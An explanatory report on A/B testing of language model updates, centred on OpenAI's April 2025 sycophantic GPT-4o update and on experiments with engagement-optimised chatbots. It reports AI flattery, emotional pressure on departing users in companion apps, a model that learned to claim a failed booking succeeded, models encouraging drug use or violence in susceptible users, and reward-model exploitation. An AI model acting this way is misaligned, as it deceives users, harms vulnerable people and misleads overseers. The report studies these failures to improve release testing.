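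When an update gives a chatbot a new personality or feature, people may use it more for a few days out of curiosity. Kohavi and colleagues suggest excluding the first week or analysing only new users, who never used the old version. They also warn that most apparent trends in the first days are noise. Even if two versions are identical, the first day's difference has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that covers 95% of results after three weeks.

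Interest in chatbots can fade without any update. In a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) found that messages, conversations and days of use declined in every group. A randomised test removes a decline that affects both arms equally, but it can still mislead if the new version loses its appeal faster than the old one and the test ends too soon. For this reason, *WeSearch* (2026) followed a one-week test of a new search system on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, with a one-month test. The gains lasted, with users clicking on 2.27% more articles. To find out whether a benefit lasts a year, a developer would have to keep a control group on the old version for much longer than a month.

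The effects of one test can carry over into the next. After a 47-day experiment at Bing, users from the new arm continued to behave differently for about three weeks. Another group had a very bad experience because of a bug, and their behaviour had not fully recovered three months later. If the developer reuses these groups, a later test will start with arms that already differ. Microsoft addressed this by assigning users afresh for each experiment, which spreads the affected users across both arms.

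Chatbots add another route, because the model may read saved notes about the user as well as the conversation so far. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it lacks evidence that this happens generally. Nie and colleagues found that models strongly copy the style of earlier messages. In one experiment, they hid emojis from the model that scored the answers, so using them did not raise the chatbot's score. The chatbot still went from an average of 0.2 emojis per answer to 0.48 during training, because it imitated emojis in the conversation history.

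When an A/B test starts, users with long histories may see little change because the new version imitates the old one's responses in those histories. When the test ends, people who return to the old version may still have notes and conversations that the new one wrote. Reassigning users makes the next comparison fair but does not delete those notes.

Users can also switch to a different model, and an analysis that drops those who do will make the update look better than it is. Suppose 70% of users in each arm are satisfied, but a third of the dissatisfied users in the new arm switch. If the developer counts only those who stay, 70 of the remaining 90 in every 100, or 78%, are satisfied, and the new version appears eight points better even though it satisfied no more users. Developers avoid this error by comparing everyone they assigned to each arm, including those who left. The switching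 is also useful evidence. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional interview, an engineer at Cursor describes studying what makes programmers quietly abandon a model mid-task.

A/B tests can also mislead when changes are tested one at a time and released together. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Five changes can be combined in 26 groups of two or more, and testing each change separately covers none of these groups.

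Developers can test all the changes together against the old version, but they won't know which change caused the result. The Taobao test compared two complete systems, so it could not separate the effect of the new model from that of the software around it. If a combined test shows harm, a developer can remove one change at a time and repeat the test. Even a combined test catches only what its metrics cover. For example, OpenAI's April update had looked good to the users in its A/B test.

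### Published results

Companies publish few A/B tests of language model updates, and many of those concern search or shopping. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes a test that compared an AI search system with the older system on 1% of traffic at Baidu, a Chinese search engine. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) describes a test of a language model that reorders the homes a property assistant recommends. The test measured how many visits users arranged through the assistant, an outcome closer to a real benefit than a click.

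| Update | Test | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI characters, version 14 (Nie and colleagues) | 10% of traffic per arm, 7 days | Engagement breadth +8.8%, depth +11.2% |
| Meta's AI characters, version 12 (Nie and colleagues) | 10% of traffic per arm, 7 days | Engagement breadth +0.05%, depth −2.9% |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 (Jackson and colleagues) | Size and length not published | Edits kept +2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups −3.13%, delay −10.3% |
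| Baidu's AI search (*Towards AI Search Paradigm*) | 1% of traffic | Reworded searches −1.45%, daily users +1.85%, time spent +0.52% |
| Property assistant (*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search*) | Equal arms, over 200,000 logged recommendations, one month | Arranged visits +4.8% |

Meta's largest gain in breadth was 8.8%. If users had been active two days a week on average, that would mean about one extra active day a week for every six users. Meta was training these characters for engagement, so the result shows that it reached its goal, but not whether users benefited from the extra time.

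Version 12 of Meta's model is a rare published example of a failed update. Before release, a preference model trained on user conversations preferred its answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. A second preference model, trained on internal conversations, preferred the new answers only 43.7% of the time. The live test showed no real gain in breadth and a loss in depth. Meta concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the first preference model, and it now treats an unusually high score as a warning.

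Cursor's result is harder to interpret because the new model also responded faster, and shorter waits may have reduced complaints. The company gives no arm sizes or confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell how much of the change was due to chance. The Taobao researchers give exact arm sizes and report more product-page views per visitor, but the shopping platform gave them no significance level or confidence interval for the increase.

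Published A/B tests probably overstate how often changes succeed, because companies have little reason to publish failed tests or releases that a guardrail stopped. At Microsoft, only about a third of the ideas tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, whereas Meta reports gains for seven of its eight released versions.

OpenAI names the kinds of metrics it uses but does not publish arm sizes, durations or effects, even for the update it withdrew. Without the arm sizes, outsiders cannot judge which harms a test could have detected. Detecting a doubling in the rate of a rare harm, for example, can take about 34,000 users per arm.

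## Case report: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made it more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of the truth or their own interests. It praised people extravagantly, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users in an A/B test had liked the update, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company published two accounts of its mistake, and newspapers later interviewed many of the people involved. No other case in which an online test favoured a regression has such a full public record.

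The flattery was easy to recognise. Fortune reported that when one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

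### How the training changes combined

OpenAI trains its model updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them on several reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, is safe, pleases users, and follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and the relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

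The April update included changes to memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how changes that each look harmless can add up. Suppose a user asks whether to open a café. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The thumbs signal starts with 20% of the weight, and three changes each move six percentage points to it from the primary signal.

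| Changes included | Weight on thumbs signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.740 | 0.660 |
| One | 26% | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Two | 32% | 0.704 | 0.696 |
| All three | 38% | 0.686 | 0.714 |

The honest answer wins with any one change, or any two. With all three, training starts to reward flattery.

One of the changes involved memory, whose effect depends on what ChatGPT has saved about each user. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that this makes the change very hard to test, because OpenAI would have to invent user profiles that cover every normal way of using ChatGPT, which is almost impossible.

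Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, thinks the thumbs reward was too easy to exploit. He infers that OpenAI trained a model to predict ratings of single answers, whereas the textbook method is to train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt. He also cites researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. ChatGPT's ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, who may enjoy hearing that their idea is good.

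### What OpenAI knew before the launch

The A/B result was good, and OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good too. But some expert testers worried about changes in tone and style, and a few felt that the model was slightly "off". According to OpenAI, none of them explicitly named sycophancy as the problem during hands-on testing.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already had a rule against flattery and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release checks.

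OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because some testers disliked it. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call". Lambert estimates that a release like this involves hundreds of signals, and that nearly all of them looked strong in this case. He argues that researchers tend to trust a number over a gut feeling because they build their careers on improving measurable scores.

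The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings and then used such ratings among its measures of the result. Better ratings would show that the training had reached its target, but they would be weak evidence that the answers had improved.

OpenAI would not have needed a large test to measure sycophancy directly. If a grader had judged 3% of the old version's replies sycophantic and 6% of the new version's, about 750 graded replies from each version would have been enough to detect the difference, by the formula used earlier for rare harms. Flattery was not rare in this update, and users complained about it right away.

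### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The Decoder (2025) reported on 26 April that Altman had already conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for praising excessively, and had promised a fix.

OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring usage, internal signals and user feedback. OpenAI says it was clear by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the flattery without changing the model's weights. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

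The detection delay was therefore about two days from full release. Lambert puts the whole episode at about three and a half days. That is quick, but OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 500 million. Giving every user a faulty version for two days causes as much exposure as giving it to 5% of them for 40 days.

OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce it, and its release notes contained too little information about it. Users had to work out why ChatGPT had started to praise them.

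### Why releasing in stages gave no protection

OpenAI first tested the update on a small group of users. This could not protect everyone else, because the company was measuring whether people liked the model, and they did. A larger test would only have made the company more confident in the update. Suppose users preferred the flattering version in 52% of side-by-side choices. Over 4,900 votes, a gap that large would appear by chance in about one in 200 tests of equally popular models. Over 49,000 votes, it would almost never appear by chance.

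The A/B test result could be accurate despite the public backlash. Most users may have mildly preferred the new version while a smaller number found it ridiculous or disturbing, and an average would not show that split.

OpenAI also went from starting the rollout to full release in about a day. Its two days of close monitoring, in effect the soak period, came afterwards, when everyone already had the update. If OpenAI had held the update at 5% over the weekend, far fewer people would have received it, but the company would also have seen only about a twentieth as many complaints.

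Users in a small test would also have found the pattern of flattery harder to spot. People don't normally know that they are in a test, and a single flattering reply may seem deserved or just odd. After the full release, people could compare screenshots. Users on X and Reddit began baiting the model into absurd answers, according to a 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Holding the update at a small share of users would have helped only if OpenAI had read their conversations for signs of flattery or had set a rollback trigger for it.

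### What employees told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's permission and others anonymously. They report that engineers produced many versions of the update with slightly different training, then kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH won the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

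In its own account, OpenAI mentions only that users liked the model. The employees reported the higher daily return rate. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. According to the article, daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure of success at the company.

The accounts also differ on the warnings. OpenAI says testers felt that something was off but did not explicitly identify sycophancy. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and flattered users with exaggerated language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The article does not date the channel, but the order of the story suggests that the team opened it before the launch. If so, OpenAI's managers had a more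 specific warning than the company has acknowledged.

A third difference concerns the version that OpenAI restored, which the company called more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version released in late March that was also sycophantic. They report that OpenAI did not want to return to a still older model because GG had improved in mathematics, science and coding. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. To Vima's article also describes the March version as still sycophantic after the rollback.

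Even with a good sycophancy metric, an A/B test only compares the new version with the old one. If the old version already flatters people, the test can show only how much worse the new one is, and a series of small changes can add up to a large one without any of them looking alarming. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI recognised the fault in HH within days, but GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

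Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot be attributed to HH alone, since it was in use for only a few days and some people had been talking to the chatbot for weeks or months. A collection of cases also cannot show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot.

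### Whether OpenAI could have known

OpenAI argues that no set of tests will catch everything, and that real use reveals subtle problems such as changes in tone. Events on the weekend of 26 April partly support this, because users quickly reported what the A/B test had missed. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) replied that OpenAI's own staff had already sensed the problem, and that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule them.

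Sycophancy was also a known risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher warned in 2021 about models that seek approval, and that Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told them that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI's argument would be more persuasive if nobody had described the fault before.

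Others think OpenAI wanted this result. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accused the company of "optimizing for engagement". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI gave more weight to user satisfaction than to preventing harm. It notes that, two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. This evidence is circumstantial, because longer testing would still have missed the sycophancy if no test measured it.

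Lambert disagrees that OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic on purpose. He calls the sycophancy a training and evaluation error, and says that the people who train model behaviour at leading AI companies have told him they aren't thinking about user retention.

Both views may be partly right. The people who adjust a model's personality may never think about retention, while product managers choose among the finished candidates partly by how many users return. A company that releases whichever of many candidates brings people back most often selects for retention, even if nobody trained the model for it. OpenAI could make this mistake with every update without intending to make ChatGPT addictive.

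### What OpenAI promised and what it changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including made-up facts, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or staff judgement, even when the A/B results were good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. In some cases, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model before launch and give feedback. Volunteers are unlikely to be typical users, but that may be an advantage, because the people who complained most loudly about HH were also unusually engaged.

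OpenAI has measured sycophancy in later releases. According to the GPT-5 system card, a safety report published with the model in August 2025, the new default model scored nearly three times as well as GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages that could provoke flattery. OpenAI also counted sycophantic replies in early A/B tests and found, in what it called preliminary results, that they were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. It lacked this kind of live measurement in April.

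An October 2025 update to the model came with new tests, including one for emotional reliance, which had been only a research topic in April. OpenAI used the tests to compare the new version with the August one. In another 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measuring whether ChatGPT was useful over the long term, instead of "just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

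The replay method that the company described in 2026 gives it another way to notice a fault that users enjoy. But outsiders can't learn from any of these measurements how bad a result must be to stop a launch. In April 2025 the company had warnings and released the update anyway, so its promise to block releases matters more than any new score, though that promise is also the hardest to check.

### The return to user signals

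GPT-5 was safer, but some users found it cold. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" inside OpenAI and wrote that the new version was not connecting with people, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One of the company's goals was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

In December, Altman wrote a "code red" memo about competition from Google. According to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback from users rather than evaluations by professionals. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, adds that Altman wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard that also measures user approval, by having users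 choose the better of two answers.

According to the Journal, Altman believed that OpenAI had mitigated the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now benefit from its advantages. One person who had worked on GPT-4o called the rise in daily users a "wow" bump, large enough to notice without statistics. The Journal gives no figure, but even a vague claim is remarkable given how little return rates usually move.

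Reading notes by ziyunli, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, include later passages from the same report, which describe a training method known internally as LUPO, or "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because the model was so popular.

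If that account is correct, GPT-4o had already received a great deal of approval training before the thumbs reward of April 2025 added more. The earlier training would also explain why the March version was sycophantic. The results suggest that people came back because of how GPT-4o talked to them, not because it reasoned better. Some of that appeal may have come from a real benefit, such as clearer explanations or kinder conversation, which tests of science and reasoning don't measure.

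The large fall in sycophantic replies with GPT-5 is the best public evidence for Altman's view that OpenAI had the problem under control. But OpenAI measured that fall before the memo called for more reliance on user signals. Further training on those signals could produce a form of flattery that the tests miss, much as one version of Meta's AI characters learned to exploit the model that predicted users' preferences. Soon after the rollback, an expert quoted by Fortune (2025) thought that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

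### The retirement of GPT-4o and the lawsuits

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it tried to remove GPT-4o, but so many users protested that it quickly restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to newer models. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day. To Vima reports that, according to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials also said privately that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

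The protests show a drawback of catching this kind of regression late. Users welcome a rollback when they dislike the fault, but if they have grown attached to it, removing it can itself cause distress. One man told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions against the model's retirement.

Most of the 300 delusion cases collected by the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, involve GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for over a year and would probably account for most cases even if it were no worse than its rivals.

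In February 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. By June, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, the coordinated proceeding had grown to at least 18 cases, and Florida had become the first US state to sue the company. Courts have yet to test the allegations. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June. The subpoena demands records on sycophancy and user retention, so investigators may see test results that OpenAI has not published.

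## Experiments on whether people reward harmful answers

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed several things at once, so its A/B test could not show whether users liked the flattery itself. An experiment can vary the flattery alone and measure what an A/B test usually leaves out, such as whether people make worse decisions afterwards. Researchers have run such experiments on flattering advice and on chatbots that try to stop people from leaving. Others have selected or trained models on engagement and approval to see how the models' behaviour changes.

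### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early attempt to make these chatbots more engaging. For each message, the chatbot generated four possible replies, a much smaller model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. The company trained the scoring model on past conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking after it.

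Chai compared each scoring model with no scoring in a live test of about 12 hours, measuring average conversation length. The best models lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Chai then ran the most promising models in 30-day tests with at least 10,000 people in each group, measuring retention, the share of new users still using the app. One of these tests compared three scoring models that predicted different things.

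| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A team that chose among the three by conversation length would have picked the one that improved retention least. The difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is about twice its uncertainty, so the ranking is plausible but not certain.

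Irvine and colleagues raised retention by almost a third by changing only which of four replies people saw. Mature products rarely see gains close to this. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model that was already weak in 2023, so it had a lot of room for improvement. The preprint is also unfinished, with the letter X in place of some results. Its biggest gap is that the company did not measure any harm. People may have talked longer because the conversations were more fun, or because the scoring model favoured replies that made them feel unable to stop.

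### Holding users back when they say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied one way to lengthen conversations that users do not enjoy. They found that users said goodbye to the chatbot before closing the app in 12% to 23% of conversations, depending on the source. A farewell signals that the person wants to leave, which gives the app a chance to change their mind.

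To see how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user in six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a farewell. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the farewell used emotional pressure to keep the user there. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% did, from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, had none. The audit cannot show why the apps differ. Chai had openly selected replies for engagement two years earlier, yet its rate was the lowest of the five. Character.ai's users create its characters, so some of the pressure there may come from the role a user wrote.

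The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. They asked 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then send a farewell. Each person got one of six replies at random and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

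| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
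| A plea not to be abandoned | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five forms of pressure kept people longer than a plain goodbye. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a follow-up with 1,160 participants, the hint made people more curious, but they expected to enjoy continuing no more than people who got the plain goodbye, with averages between 56 and 58 out of 100 in both groups. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of people kept replying out of politeness.

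An A/B test that measured session length would show all of this as an improvement. The hint added 82 seconds, or 9%, to a session of about 15 minutes. If one conversation in five ended with a farewell, the average session would still grow by nearly 2%, which a large service could easily detect.

As the last column shows, needy or coercive replies made people much more likely to say they would quit, so a long test that tracks return visits might catch them. The hint kept people longest without making them any more likely to say they would quit. A developer who tried all six replies and kept the best performer would choose the hint.

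These experiments are limited because the researchers paid participants, told them when to say goodbye, and did not track whether anyone quit an app. The harm was also small, a minute and a half of unwanted chat. Still, the result shows that use can rise while enjoyment stays the same, so a metric based on use does not measure whether people enjoy the product more.

### Ratings of flattering advice

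Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both how much people approved of an answer and how it affected their judgement. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts where other users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

In the main experiment, 800 people in the United States each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the model. According to a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated their version on seven-point scales.

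People who talked to the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. A company that recorded only ratings and willingness to return would have judged this version better. But its users were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

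In two further experiments with 1,605 people, participants imagined themselves in a conflict, read advice about it and then wrote to the other person. Half of those who read flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who read critical advice. Flattery affected people's judgement just as much when the researchers told them the advice came from an AI.

This harm is especially hard to see in an A/B test. Participants often described the flattering version as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they had no reason to complain about it. Much of the harm also falls on the friend or relative who never gets an apology. That person may not use the chatbot, in which case the developer's metrics would not include them.

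The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, which they explain by saying that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The flattering version sided with users about as often as commercial chatbots did, but the critical one was much harsher than anything a company would release. The gap in ratings could therefore mean that people dislike criticism, rather than that they would reward a chatbot for flattering them more than it already does.

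Two studies from 2026 help separate these explanations, but their results differ. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with objective, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic versions. People were less satisfied with the objective version than with the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41), and trusted it less. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly differently from the ordinary one on respect, satisfaction or trust. The number of exchanges also varied little, from 3.28 with the strongly sycophantic version to 3.57 with the objective one.

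This is the clearest result against the idea that users always reward flattery. If it holds more widely, making a normal chatbot more flattering might not improve its A/B test results. Making it more objective would still look like a regression, and a rollback trigger based on satisfaction could lead the developer to undo an improvement.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that people preferred a sycophantic chatbot to a neutral or challenging one. In one of its experiments, 500 people had short conversations with all three, then chose which one they would most like to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third who would have if all three were equally popular. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most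 useful advice.

The two studies may disagree because they asked different questions. People who try three chatbots can notice which one feels warmest, but people who rate a single chatbot have no such comparison, so a side-by-side choice may reward flattery more than a thumbs-up does. OpenAI's experience also suggests that users can prefer extra flattery, since users in its A/B test preferred the GPT-4o update to a version that was already sycophantic.

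### What a model learns from thumbs-up ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how, when a model can tell users apart, most people's ratings can fail to outweigh those of the few who reward bad answers.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had trained to be safe. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, which rated each conversation positive or negative. They trained the model on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. A company that retrains its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings from live users would follow a similar loop.

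At first, all of the simulated users gave ratings that a model could exploit, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage people who wanted to return to drugs or violence, because those users rewarded encouragement.

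The researchers then made the therapy scenario more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model could read a short background description of each user. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible in this way, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not say outright that these users were gullible. Training on user ratings also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

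A staged rollout could easily miss a fault like this. If staff read 100 random conversations from a canary, they would expect to find two with susceptible users, and they would have a 13% chance of finding none. Average ratings would also look fine, because 98% of users would still get good answers.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users because repeated training on real ones would be expensive and could harm them. They decided in advance that some simulated users would reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such ratings, but not how many real users would give them. Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence that people do reward harmful answers, though for milder harm. Williams and colleagues also used background descriptions, which makes their result more relevant to chatbots with memory.

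### A release decision with three measurements

A developer could release a harmful update while following a rule that looks sensible. Suppose a company runs an A/B test with 100,000 users in each arm and agrees to release the new version if thumbs-up ratings and the share of users who return the next day both rise by a statistically significant amount. The new version is more willing than the old one to endorse harmful plans, such as stopping a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor, but the company does not measure this.

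To see how clear each change is, we can divide it by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference caused by chance alone:

standard error = √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*}

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates, and *n* is the number of users per arm. A change of more than about two standard errors is significant at the usual 5% level. The last column uses the earlier formula for group size.

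| Share of users who | Old version | New version | Change in standard errors | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a thumbs-up | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.5 | 39,000 |
| Return the next day | 52.0% | 52.6% | 2.7 | 109,000 |
| Get an endorsement of a harmful plan | 0.1% | 0.4% | 13.4 | 4,300 |

Both of the company's metrics pass, so it releases the update. The change it did not measure, the rise in harmful endorsements, is by far the clearest of the three. It is also the smallest in percentage points, but rare events vary less in absolute terms. With the old version, 100 users would get a harmful endorsement, give or take 10. With the new one, 400 would, give or take 20. Chance almost never produces a gap of 300 when the counts vary so little. The number of people who return the next day varies by about 158 in each group, so an increase of 600 is much less conclusive.

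The update would bring back 600 more users and produce 300 more endorsements of harmful plans. If the company then released it to 10 million users, about 30,000 more of them would receive such an endorsement over the same length of time.

To detect the harm, the company would need a classifier that checks all of the test conversations. If staff read the conversations of 1,000 users from each arm, they would expect to find one case with the old version and four with the new, too few to tell whether the versions differ. Even the imperfect classifier from the earlier example would flag about 190 users in the old arm and 460 in the new one, a gap of more than ten standard errors.

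The harm may also affect only a few people. If all the endorsements went to the most susceptible 2% of users, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the rate among them would rise from one in 20 to one in five.

### Whether engagement metrics select for harm

The invented company wanted to help its users but still chose a harmful update. Any developer who keeps whichever version scores best on approval and use will also keep a harmful behaviour if that behaviour raises the scores. The experiments on advice, farewells and simulated ratings each support part of this argument, but none measured approval, return visits and harm in the same group of live users. They show that choosing versions this way can favour harmful behaviour, but not how often it does.

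A common reply is that engagement also falls when a model is useless, so tracking it also gives developers a reason to improve quality. The Chai trials support this. Adding one second of delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6%. Selecting replies that users were unlikely to reject improved retention twice as much as selecting replies that kept them talking. When Chai scored replies by their predicted rating out of four stars, avoiding replies likely to get one or two stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, while aiming for four stars had almost no measurable effect.

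The Bing bug is a counterexample. A developer who sees conversations get longer cannot tell from length alone whether the answers improved or users found it harder to leave.

Another reply is that short-term approval corrects itself, because people eventually tire of a chatbot that flatters or pressures them. There is some evidence for this. In Chai's table, the model that produced the longest conversations did least for 30-day retention. People who read a needy or coercive farewell also said they would be more likely to quit. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analysed what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy, describes people who stopped believing its feedback because it praised everything. However, only about 1.3% of the discussions raised this problem with trust, and other users said the validation had helped them.

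The evidence on the other side is at least as strong. The hint that kept people longest did not increase their intention to quit, and people who had just received flattering advice were more willing to return for more. A longer test also helps only if users notice the harm and blame the chatbot. Someone who loses a friend after refusing to apologise may blame the friend and go to the chatbot for sympathy. Chai's 30 days are the longest period in these experiments, but Chai did not measure harm. Only studies that follow people's lives as well as their use of the app could settle the question.

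Because approval and engagement can mislead, the most practical reply is to add a guardrail metric that can block the release. In the hypothetical test, a guardrail on harmful endorsements would need only about 4,300 users per arm, so the company could have stopped the update before 5% of its test users had seen it. The calculation holds as long as the company has anticipated the harm and can detect it automatically.

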